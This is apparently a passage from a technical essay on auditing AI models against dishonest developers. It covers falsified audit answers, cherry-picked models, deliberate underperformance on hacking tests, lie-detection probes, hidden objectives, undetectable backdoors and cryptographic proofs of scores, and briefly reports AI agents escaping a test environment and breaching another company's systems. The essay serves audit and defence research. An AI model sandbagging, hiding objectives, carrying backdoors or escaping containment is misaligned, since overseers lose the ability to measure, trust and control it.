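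Hiding the questions still helps the auditor. In the ordinary audit, a developer could guarantee a pass by falsifying two answers. When the questions are hidden, a developer that falsifies ten answers runs the same 2% risk of exposure but still fails nearly half the time. Much of the benefit therefore comes from making the result uncertain, so an auditor that wants this benefit should not let the developer repeat the audit until it passes.

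Making the candidate set larger does not improve detection. With 20,000 candidates instead of 2,000, the formula gives about 2,200 changes, but that is still 11% of the answers, and detection by canaries depends on the share of answers that are false. The reason to use a large candidate set is that it can better represent the model's real work.

### Results on three datasets

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets. The first covers 30,000 credit-card customers. The second, from COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending, covers 6,172 people. The third, HateDay, contains 81,000 Twitter posts for studying hate speech. In each case the auditor retrieves half of the candidate set, the tolerance is half of the true gap, and the developer wants an 80% chance of passing. The detection rates below are for 50 canaries.

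| Dataset and grouping | True gap | Changes, known questions | Changes, hidden questions | Detection, known | Detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, education | 0.044 | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 0.009 | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit cards, age | 0.027 | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
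| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

With only five canaries, the highest detection rate is 21%, for race in COMPAS. Falsification is hardest to detect in HateDay because the true gap is tiny and the smaller language group makes up only 8% of the posts, so changing a few answers is enough to hide the gap.

Hiding the questions roughly doubles detection in most rows, but this is because the developer is required to remove the whole gap, where the ordinary audit requires removing only half. In all seven rows the margin γ is larger than the tolerance, so the theorem's target is a gap below zero, which no developer can reach. Godinot and colleagues mention that this happens in some of their settings, and they then count the changes needed to remove the gap completely. That takes twice the share of falsified answers needed in the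 ordinary audit.

A developer who cheats would probably change fewer answers than the table assumes. For COMPAS and race, the normal approximation suggests that about 94 changes would give an 80% chance of passing, compared with the 156 in the table. Fifty canaries would catch 94 changes about 75% of the time. That is better than the 68% for an ordinary audit, but by much less than the table implies.

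### Using prior knowledge

An auditor may have much more prior knowledge than a set of canaries. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor that has its own dataset with a correct answer for every question. A competent model should mostly agree with those answers, so the auditor sets a limit, τ, on how far a model's answers may differ from them and treats any larger difference as a sign of manipulation. Allowing for a normal number of mistakes avoids the false alarms that human-labelled canaries cause, but it also lets a dishonest developer falsify some answers undetected, as long as the total difference stays within τ.

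The auditor has to keep its dataset private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the developer knows what the auditor expects, it can always choose answers that look both fair and plausible. They reason that an audit makes sense only if some fair model would meet the auditor's expectations, and a developer that knows those expectations can copy that model's answers. Public benchmark data is therefore a poor choice, however good its labels are.

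If the dataset is private, the developer's best approach is to start from its honest answers and change as few as possible. The chance of catching the developer then depends on how unfair the auditor's labels are. If the labels show no gap between the groups, changing answers to close the gap tends to bring them closer to what the auditor expects, and detection falls to zero. If closing the gap in the labels would require changing them by the full limit τ, the auditor catches every developer that cheats this way. The calculation assumes that honest models never exceed τ and that every model within the limit is equally likely, which an auditor could rarely confirm.

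Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the idea on US census records from Minnesota, where models predicted whether a person had a job, and on photographs of celebrities, where models predicted features such as whether the person was smiling. Without falsification, the models' answers differed from the labels on roughly 10% to 20% of the questions. A dishonest developer could falsify answers within that margin to hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points, which was often the model's entire gap.

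The researchers then varied the size of the audit from 100 to 5,000 questions. When models judged whether someone was smiling, the gap that a developer could hide shrank to zero as the audit grew. Good models nearly always agree on this task, so the auditor could set a strict limit. In the other three cases they plotted, a developer could still hide some unfairness however many questions the auditor asked. This is discouraging for hiring or lending, where honest models make many mistakes and people may disagree about the right answer.

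An auditor can combine prior knowledge with hidden questions. It can retrieve the answers privately and compare them with its own labels, so the developer doesn't know which answers the auditor will see or how strictly it will judge them.

### Adaptive questions

An auditor can also choose each question based on the answers so far. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) uses this approach against a different kind of cheating, in which a company answers honestly during the audit and switches to another model afterwards. The new model must give the same answers to the audit's questions, because the auditor could ask them again, but it may answer all others differently.

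They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate of the gap would remain accurate, to within a chosen error, for every model the company could switch to. The auditor starts with all the models the company might be using and, after each answer, discards those that contradict it. It picks questions to narrow the range of possible gaps as fast as possible and stops when the range is small enough.

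A random sample does not give this protection. Suppose a group has 200 members and the auditor asks about 100 of them at random. The auditor can estimate the current approval rate quite well. But if the company's models are flexible enough, the company can later change its decisions on the other 100 and shift the rate by up to 50 percentage points.

Yan and Zhang found the best strategy for choosing questions without randomness, but showed that even estimating how many questions it needs is computationally intractable in general. They therefore designed a faster method that comes close to the best strategy. They tested the faster method on COMPAS and a dataset of student performance, with 20 to 120 questions. For every number of questions they tried, it left the company less room to change the gap than random sampling did.

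Those experiments used logistic regression, a simple type of model, and the auditor has to know which type the company uses. The advantage disappears for more powerful models. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model can fit any set of answers, no method of choosing questions beats random sampling. The auditor then learns nothing from one answer about the others, so only the number of questions from each group matters. The range of gaps still open to the company is 2 minus the sum of the shares of the two groups that the auditor has checked. If the auditor checks 20% of both groups, the range is 1.6 out of a possible 2, so the audit has ruled out only a fifth of it.

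Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness such a company can add after passing. The company can always increase the gap by at least (N − B)/s, where N is the number of people whose decisions it could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number of questions in the audit, and s is the size of the larger group. If each group has 1,000 people and half of each group is approved, N is 1,000, and an audit of 400 questions leaves room for an increase of 0.6. In their experiments, ordinary models left less room for manipulation than this. Asking more questions reduced that room but did not eliminate it.

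Adaptive questioning therefore gives little protection against the developers of large neural networks. It also assumes that the developer answers truthfully during the audit, so it can't protect against false answers. The hidden-question protocol has the opposite weakness, since it addresses false answers during the audit but not changes to the model afterwards. An auditor worried about both would need to repeat the audit without warning or have a way to check that the model in use is the one it tested.

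### Tests of dangerous capabilities

These methods suit fairness audits, which require thousands of quick yes-or-no decisions. In tests of dangerous capabilities, canaries work better but the questions are harder to hide.

In the 200-question hacking test, a model must score below 60 to pass. If a model's true score is 150, the developer has to turn at least 91 right answers into wrong ones. Suppose the auditor has already seen the model answer five of the questions correctly through the public service, and uses them as canaries. With q = 0.8, these canaries would expose the cheating about 96% of the time. If the true score is 61, the developer needs only two false answers, and the same canaries would expose the cheating about 12% of the time. Canaries are therefore far better at exposing a large lie about a very capable model than a small one about a borderline model, and the large lie is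 the more important one to catch for safety.

A failed canary is weaker evidence here than in a loan audit, because a language model may solve a problem one day and fail it the next without any falsification. If a model repeats each success 90% of the time, at least one of five canaries will fail in about 41% of audits where nothing was falsified. The auditor would have to run each canary several times or act only when several fail. The auditor also needs a reliable earlier record of what the model can do, which may not exist for a model that has never left the company.

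Private retrieval fits this kind of test less well. The developer would have to see and answer every candidate question, which would use up questions that are expensive to write, and a model may take hours to answer just one. The developer could also give wrong answers to all the candidates without knowing which ones count, because, unlike a bank trying to look fair, it has no balance between groups to maintain.

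Finally, canaries only expose a difference between what the model did before and what it does in the audit. If the model underperforms everywhere, including in the public service, every canary will match the false result, and the auditor would need to examine the model's internals to find out what it can really do.

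## What access to weights, code and training data reveals

If a model underperforms in every setting, the auditor has to examine more than its answers, and companies have resisted this. In 2021 Google, lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls that claim unsubstantiated and argues the opposite.

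A limited number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot show that there are none, because nobody can test every possible input. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe most outside testing as "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe".

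### What each kind of access adds

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next piece of text and then choosing one. Auditors who see these probabilities can search more efficiently for inputs that cause harmful behaviour. They can also see when a model picked the wrong option on a hacking question but gave the right one almost the same probability, in which case it may be more capable than its score indicates.

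Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes between receiving a question and answering it. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the model's answers across sample conversations, but access to activations lets the auditor check whether the model's internal state differs between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can use the activations to tell the two groups apart, the model is unlikely to treat them differently. Tlaie and Farrell add that a model's internals can reveal a harmful ability regardless of how the model is deployed. This is useful when the developer controls the test settings.

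An auditor who has the weights can run the model itself, so the developer can no longer alter the answers or add hidden instructions. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples). Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Suppose a model scores 31 on the 200-question hacking test, then 150 after the auditor fine-tunes it on a few dozen solved problems from outside the test. A few dozen examples are probably too few to teach that much hacking, so the model most likely had the ability already. If the score stays at 31, the auditor learns less, because the cause may be poor fine-tuning.

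Code, documentation and internal test results help an auditor understand how the developer built the model and where the developer took shortcuts. They also save time, since an auditor fine-tuning a large model from scratch can spend weeks adjusting settings that the developer has already worked out. An auditor with the training data can look for the causes of a problem. Researchers have found previously overlooked hateful and child-abuse material in widely used datasets. A distrustful auditor could also search the data for test questions paired with deliberately wrong answers.

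The last kind of access is to records of the models that the developer trained, tested and decided not to release. Auditors rarely ask for these records, but without them they cannot tell whether a good result is typical of the developer's work or the best of many attempts.

Casper and colleagues make a strong case that deeper access allows better tests. However, they focus mainly on finding flaws in a model, and less on the possibility that a developer supplies false material. An auditor who is given the wrong checkpoint and fine-tunes it learns only what that checkpoint can do. A developer can also remove incriminating files from a dataset before sharing it.

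The methods proposed for preventing leaks also affect how much the auditor has to trust the developer. One is an interface through which auditors run their own analyses on the company's servers but cannot copy the weights. The auditor still has to trust the developer to run those analyses honestly. Another is to bring auditors to a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Tlaie and Farrell also suggest secure enclaves.

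Auditors often get far less access than this, even after a serious incident. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR carried out the only outside investigation. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

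### Measuring the value of access

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much deeper access improves an audit, and whether more queries or more computing power could replace it. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see and produces a verdict. They then varied three resources:

- Access started with the model's final answer, then added its confidence, then its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output.
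- Data was the number of queries.
- Compute was the size of the probe.

They trained probes 64 times for each combination, with different random choices, and repeated the exercise for three audit tasks.

The first task was to estimate the demographic parity gap, as in the loan audit, using 1,650 small classifiers. Deeper access reduced the error in the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and going from 4 queries to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. A bank that refuses to reveal its loan model's internals could offer more queries instead, provided its answers are honest.

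### Detecting manipulated answers

In the second task, the probe had to tell dishonest answers from honest ones. To give a dishonest answer, the developer responds to the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the decision and look plausible. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers, used about 1,050 of them to train the probes, and tested the probes on about 240 held-out classifiers.

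They measured success with AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a random manipulated response than to a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows the average gain from each additional kind of access, with a running total.

| What the auditor sees | Average gain | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| The model's yes-or-no answer | – | 0.50 |
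| Also its confidence | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Also the last hidden layer | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Also the middle hidden layer | Almost none | 0.64 |
| Also the first hidden layer | 0.05 | 0.69 |

When the probe saw only yes-or-no answers, it did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A "yes" doesn't show which application produced it, so the probe would have to learn the whole model to notice that the answer was wrong. The first hidden layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and retains details that later layers discard.

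More training data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and larger probes rarely helped. The averages include probes trained on a single query per model, which performed close to chance at every level of access, so an auditor with enough data should do better than 0.69.

Even a score of 0.69 could be useful. In the earlier loan audit, the developer falsified two of 400 answers, and five canaries had about a 2% chance of exposing this. Suppose the auditor uses a probe with this score and flags any answer it rates as more suspicious than 95% of honest ones. If the probe's scores for honest and false answers are normally distributed with equal spread, the auditor would flag at least one of the two false answers about 32% of the time. The auditor would also flag about 20 honest answers, and would need another way to tell which of the flagged answers were false.

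Detection also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute input more crudely, the model's confidence alone allowed near-perfect detection. An auditor might therefore catch a careless developer from output probabilities but need access to the hidden layers to catch a careful one.

These figures all assume that the developer reports real activations from the model, but for the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues argue that inventing consistent activations across several layers would be harder than reversing an answer, which seems likely, but they did not test it. An auditor with the true weights could run the query itself and compare the results, so it would not need a probe for this task. The experiment is therefore most relevant when a developer agrees to share activations but not weights.

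### From small classifiers to frontier models

The classifiers in this experiment take five numbers as input and have three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. Goyal and colleagues could train 1,500 of them on artificial data and know which responses were false. No auditor has hundreds of frontier models with labelled examples of cheating to train a probe on.

The experiment shows that an audit can fail because the auditor lacks information that extra queries and computing power do not supply. This should also apply to large models whenever the auditor sees only a short verdict, such as "pass" or "fail". The score of 0.50 probably won't carry over to written answers, because a paragraph reveals much more about the question that produced it. There is also little reason to expect the same layers to give the same gains in a model with 80 layers instead of three.

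The third task gives some evidence about larger models. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, the researchers had told the models either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user, and they gave the probes the user's question and the reply but not that instruction. Probes with no hidden layers scored 0.90 on average when trained on 3,000 examples. Probes with one hidden layer averaged 0.92 with only 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Further layers added very little, unlike in the second task.

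The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training examples, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models deliberately gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about weapons or hacking, the probes did no better than guessing for two of the models. An auditor would face a similar task in the 200-question test. Adding training examples often made the probes worse at detecting new kinds of lies, perhaps because they became too specialised. An auditor who reports that a lie detector found nothing should therefore also report which kinds of lies it can detect.

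Goyal and colleagues also cite *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues run as a game. A team with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. This result from a language model supports Casper and colleagues' argument. But the successful team had both weights and data, so the comparison doesn't show which made the difference, and one game is too few to estimate how often auditors with deeper access would succeed.

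Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together, based on the audit's purpose. This seems right, although a dishonest developer would have an incentive to offer whichever resource helps the auditor least. For example, unlimited queries would help a great deal with a fairness audit but hardly at all with detecting manipulated yes-or-no answers.

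### Cherry-picked models

A developer can also mislead an auditor with a genuine model, true answers and accurate code. The developer trains many acceptable models, keeps the one whose results best suit its interests, and doesn't mention the rest. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) calls this soft manipulation. It works because models with almost the same overall accuracy often give different outputs for individual cases.

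Chou and colleagues trained between 2,398 and 2,782 models on each of four datasets, varying ordinary choices such as the type of model and the random starting point. They compared these with a reference model that an honest analyst might have chosen, counting the people for whom at least one model of similar accuracy reached the opposite decision.

| Dataset | Error within 1% of reference | Same, with further checks | Error within 5% of reference |
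|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
| Census incomes | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| German credit | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

Further checks on fairness between groups and on other measures of accuracy reduced the problem but did not remove it. A lender in a dispute with a rejected applicant could therefore often find a respectable model that supports its decision.

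Cherry-picking a model can also change overall estimates. Chou and colleagues' reference model attributed 32% of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California to climate change. Other models within 1% of its error gave figures from −11% to 48%. The further checks narrowed the range to between 1% and 32%, but a company facing a climate lawsuit could still have picked a model that showed almost no effect.

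In hard manipulation, the developer edits the model's parameters directly to get the result it wants. Chou and colleagues could reverse the decision for every person they considered except one, with little loss of accuracy and no change to other people's scored results. Their analysis of what an auditor would catch depends on what the developer has to disclose:

| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Cherry-picked model |
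|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| Also black-box testing | Missed | Missed |
| Also training data and code | Caught | Missed |
| Also a plan registered before training | Caught | Caught |

An auditor with the training data and code can detect an edited model, because rerunning the code produces the unedited one. But rerunning the code doesn't reveal cherry-picking, because it produces exactly the model that the developer disclosed. To catch cherry-picking, the auditor needs to know which models the developer planned to train and how it promised to choose among them.

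This analysis assumes that developers fear penalties for outright lies, so it fits the opportunistic developer better than the malicious one. A malicious developer could supply false code, or search in secret and then register a plan designed to produce the model it already prefers. Pre-registration is therefore much stronger if the auditor can also check that no undeclared training took place.

Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in ten areas including hiring, credit and bail. Every area required some documentation, and most allowed regulators or courts to request code or training data in some cases. None required pre-registration. A pre-registered plan would soon be out of date for products that change constantly, so for these Chou and colleagues suggest keeping dated copies of each version, so that any dispute is about the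 version that made the decision.

Their experiments used tables of data, and they caution that language models may behave differently. But selective disclosure has already happened with language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. Many of the variants listed in the paper identified themselves as Meta's Llama. Models can be wrong about their own origin, but so many consistent answers make the attribution to Meta fairly convincing.

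A developer that can test many variants privately and publish only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. This distorts the ranking even if no one falsifies a vote. If 27 equally good variants each receive a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

The same thing can happen in a safety test, where the developer wants a low score. Suppose a model has a one-in-three chance of answering each of the 200 hacking questions correctly, for an expected score of about 67. It would score under the limit of 60 about 14% of the time. If the developer tests 27 equally capable variants, the chance that at least one scores under 60 is about 98%. An auditor shown only a low-scoring variant should retest it with new questions, which removes the advantage of a lucky score. Retesting doesn't help if the developer picked a variant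 that really is weaker and intends to deploy another.

### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test finds

An auditor with the true weights may still be unable to find some of the model's behaviour. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone who knows its secret key control a model's output through small changes to the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays another company to train its loan model. The company could use a backdoor to sell applicants a service that tells them which minor details to change so that the bank's model approves their loans.

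Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be hidden in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) when the auditor has only black-box access. Even if the auditor could query both the clean and backdoored versions, it could not feasibly find a single input on which they differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.

The second result applies to an auditor who has the complete model and its training data. It covers only particular training methods for simple networks and assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Under those assumptions, no efficient test can tell whether the model contains a backdoor. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, so the result does not rule out exhaustive searches that would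 take impractically long.

The theorem shows what a malicious trainer could do in these cases. It doesn't show that anyone has done it, or that white-box inspection would fail on a frontier language model. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that the 2022 white-box results cover only networks with one hidden layer, and that one of the two backdoors gives its owner no more power than an outsider could get without the key. They prove a stronger form of undetectability for a restricted class of deep networks. They describe a 2024 extension to some language models as far from practical because it depends on very slow cryptographic tools.

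The black-box result is the more immediate problem for an audit because it applies so widely. An auditor who has only queried a classifier and found no backdoor should not report that there is none. Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor either, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the black-box kind can survive further training.

Results are more encouraging for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on corrupted training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender with white-box access can reconstruct such a backdoor's trigger rule. The defender needs examples labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor, and needs as many as the attacker used. This works because training on such examples taught the rule to the attacker's model, so the defender can learn the same rule by repeating the training. In experiments on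 four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

This is reassuring about outsiders who slip corrupted data into a training set. It offers less protection against the developer, who also controls the weights and the random numbers used in training. Kaneko's proof does not cover backdoors planted through either. The auditor would also need examples of the trigger, which a dishonest developer would keep secret.

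Another approach removes backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their example is a program that adds numbers but gets 15% of possible sums wrong. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, such as 7, asks the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then asks it to add the results, 27 and 23, which gives 50. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user doesn't need to know which sums are wrong, and whoever corrupted the program cannot predict which sums the user will request.

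The method works for addition because the answer to one sum follows from the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers roughly follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a straight line. A dishonest developer cannot break these patterns, because they are properties of the correct answers and not of the model, and the auditor needs only black-box access. But nobody knows of a comparable pattern in the correct answers to questions about hacking or biology, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their 2024 results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real systems.

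The 2022 paper suggests checking the training instead of the finished model. The developer would prove that it had followed an agreed training procedure, using random numbers that the auditor supplied or that several parties generated together. This would prevent the white-box backdoors in the theorem, which depend on tampering with those numbers. But this approach would take much more computation than ordinary training, and someone other than the developer would have to know enough to specify the procedure.

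## Cryptographic proofs of evaluation results

Proving that a model got a certain score takes far less computation than proving how the developer trained it, because the proof covers only one run of the finished model on each question. The auditor no longer has to trust the developer's answers, and the developer can keep its weights secret.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, using models ranging from simple classifiers to a small language model. The developer publishes a hash of its weights. For each test question, it also publishes the model's answer and a proof that the weights with that hash produced it. Anyone can then mark the answers and work out the score.

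The developer can instead prove only the final score and keep the answers private. This takes extra computation, and someone has to check the marking program. Published answers are more useful to an auditor, who can search them for problems the test was not designed to find, such as poor results for one group despite a good average. In a hacking test, however, the right answers may be too dangerous to publish.

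### From weights to whole numbers

Cryptographic proofs work with whole numbers. AI models usually use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after each step. The rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds the numbers, so the same model can give slightly different results on two machines. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that one changed token (a word or part of a word) can change everything the model writes after it.

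The developer therefore makes a quantised copy of the model, in which every number is a whole number. The simplest method is to multiply each number by an agreed scale and drop any remaining decimals. With a scale of 100, a weight of 0.374 becomes 37 and an input of 2.5 becomes 250. Their product is 9,250, which the developer divides by 100 and rounds down to 92. This represents 0.92, while the exact answer is 0.935. The proof has to cover the rounding as well as the multiplication.

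All the arithmetic takes place modulo a prime number, p, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 101, for example, 102 is the same as 1, and −12 is the same as 89. Mathematicians call this set of numbers a finite field.

Wrapping makes cheating possible, because a false result that differs from the true one by exactly the prime p looks correct. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) avoids this by using a prime about 255 bits long, far larger than any number in the model's calculations. Solberg uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, which computers handle much faster, but has to show at every step that the numbers stay small enough not to wrap. The largest sums in the model's matrix products reach about a quarter of the limit.

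The developer can now write the whole calculation as a list of equations, called constraints. For example, a constraint might set one number equal to the sum of certain products. If all the constraints hold, the model's answer was computed correctly. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters, Solberg counts about 600 billion committed numbers. That is too many for the auditor to check individually, and if the weights are secret, the auditor must not see them.

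### Checking a matrix product without recomputing it

Language models spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, and an auditor can check a matrix product with much less work than it takes to calculate one. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]].

Their product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose the developer claims that it is

C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]].

The auditor picks a random vector r, made of two numbers between 0 and 100. If C really is the product, multiplying r by C gives the same result as multiplying it by B and then by A. With r = (2, 5) and arithmetic modulo 101:

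- Br = (5×2 + 6×5, 7×2 + 8×5) = (40, 54).
- A(Br) = (1×40 + 2×54, 3×40 + 4×54) = (148, 336), which is (47, 33) modulo 101.
- Cr = (19×2 + 22×5, 43×2 + 51×5) = (148, 341), which is (47, 38) modulo 101.

Since 33 and 38 differ, the claim is false. They differ by 5 because the false entry is too large by 1, and the auditor multiplied it by the second number in r. The auditor would miss the error only if that number were 0, which has a probability of 1/101. The probability of missing any other false product is also at most 1/101.

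The method saves no computation with matrices this small, but with two matrices of 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns each, ordinary multiplication takes 125 billion individual multiplications, while the check takes 75 million.

A 1% chance of escaping detection is too high if the developer can try again, as it usually can. In most of these systems, the developer produces the proof alone and derives the random numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, so it can alter a message and retry in private until a false proof passes. With p = 101, this would take around 100 attempts. A prime of 2.1 billion is still too small because a computer can make billions of attempts, so Solberg draws the random numbers from an extended field with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

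A false proof has about a 2⁻¹⁰³ chance of passing per attempt. A developer making a trillion attempts a second for a century would have about a one-in-three-billion chance of success. Liang and colleagues calculate that their random checks contribute a total error below 2⁻²⁰⁹.

### Sumcheck

In the example, the auditor needed to know both matrices, but in a real audit, B might contain the secret weights. Sumcheck, a protocol from the early 1990s, lets the auditor check the product using a single value derived from each matrix.

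To see how, number the rows and columns 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 2. The entry in row i and column j is then

A(i, j) = 1 + 2i + j and B(i, j) = 5 + 2i + j.

The true product has the formula 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij, and the developer's false product has 19 + 24i + 3j + 5ij. Formulas like these also give values for rows and columns that do not exist, such as A(2, 7) = 12. The extra values are useful because the formulas for two different matrices rarely agree at a random point.

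1. The auditor picks a random point, such as (2, 3). The true product's formula gives 100 there. The false one gives 106, or 5 modulo 101.
2. By the rule for multiplying matrices, the value must equal A(2, 0) × B(0, 3) + A(2, 1) × B(1, 3), which is 5×8 + 6×10 = 100. A developer that claimed the false product now has to defend a total of 5.
3. The developer sends a formula, g(x), for the terms in this sum. The honest formula is g(x) = A(2, x) × B(x, 3) = 40 + 18x + 2x². The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total. The honest formula gives 40 + 60 = 100, so a developer defending 5 has to send a different one.
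4. The auditor picks a random x, such as 7, and checks that g(7) equals A(2, 7) × B(7, 3). The honest formula passes, since both are 264. A false formula of the same kind can agree with the honest one at no more than two of the 101 possible values of x, so it almost always fails.

A real matrix has many more columns, but each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. At the end, the auditor needs one value from the formula for the weights. The developer supplies this value and a proof that the value matches the weights the developer committed to. In Liang and colleagues' design, random numbers mask the commitment and the messages in each round, so the auditor learns nothing about the weights beyond what the score implies.

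### Lookup tables

A model applies nonlinear functions between its matrix products. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. Expressing an exponential through additions and multiplications would take a great many constraints, so the developer and auditor use a table of allowed inputs and their correct outputs. The developer then proves that every input-output pair it used appears in the table.

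Suppose the table contains 1, 4 and 9, and the calculation used 4, 4 and 9. The developer states how often it used each entry, and the auditor picks a random number β and checks that

1/(β+4) + 1/(β+4) + 1/(β+9) = 0/(β+1) + 2/(β+4) + 1/(β+9).

If the developer had used 5 in place of one of the 4s, the left side would contain 1/(β+5). The right side has no matching term, so the two sides would differ for almost every β. In practice, the developer first uses another random value to combine each input and its output into one number, then proves the equation with sumcheck.

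The auditor has to compute the table itself, since a developer that could choose the table could choose the function. The check would also miss a false value used exactly p times, where p is the field's prime. The false terms would add up to p/(β+5), which is zero modulo p. Solberg's longest test involves about 700 billion lookups, far more than the prime of 2.1 billion, so the system splits them into groups, each smaller than p.

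The developer combines these checks into a proof for the whole model by starting with the final answer and working backwards. Each layer's check leaves a claim to prove about that layer's input, which is the previous layer's output. The last claim is about the test question, which the auditor already knows.

### Committing to the model before seeing the questions

A valid proof means little if the developer trained the model on the test. Liang and colleagues prevent this with a fixed order of events, known as commit-then-challenge:

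1. The auditor decides how to score the model and which scores are acceptable.
2. The developer fixes the model's structure and sends a commitment to its weights.
3. The auditor chooses the questions and reveals them.
4. The developer runs the committed model and proves the score.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is acceptable.

Here the developer commits to the model's weights, which determine its answers, whereas in the hidden-question protocol of Godinot and colleagues it commits to a table of answers that may be false. The developer sees the questions once it can no longer change the model, so the auditor needs new questions for the next audit. The auditor also has to record abandoned audits, because otherwise the developer could commit to many models, one after another, and publish only the best result.

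The proof also has to cover how the model writes its answers. Language models often choose tokens partly at random, and a developer that wants a low score on the 200-question hacking test could rerun each question until the model gets it wrong. Solberg prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number that the verifier supplies. The proof covers the rule for when the model stops writing, so the developer cannot cut off an answer just before the solution.

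The proof covers all the text the model received, including any standing instructions from the company, so the auditor can rule out hidden instructions by insisting on seeing that text in full.

The developer may also fail to produce a proof for some questions. An honest developer can fail this way because a number in the quantised model occasionally falls outside the range the proof system allows. An auditor who cannot see the weights cannot check whether this is the reason. When the developer is trying to show that a model is weak, the safest rule is to count every unproved answer as correct.

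### Proving times

Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These figures are for 512-token texts on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The developer also has to commit to the weights once per model, which takes about two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models and would take about half an hour for the largest at the same rate.

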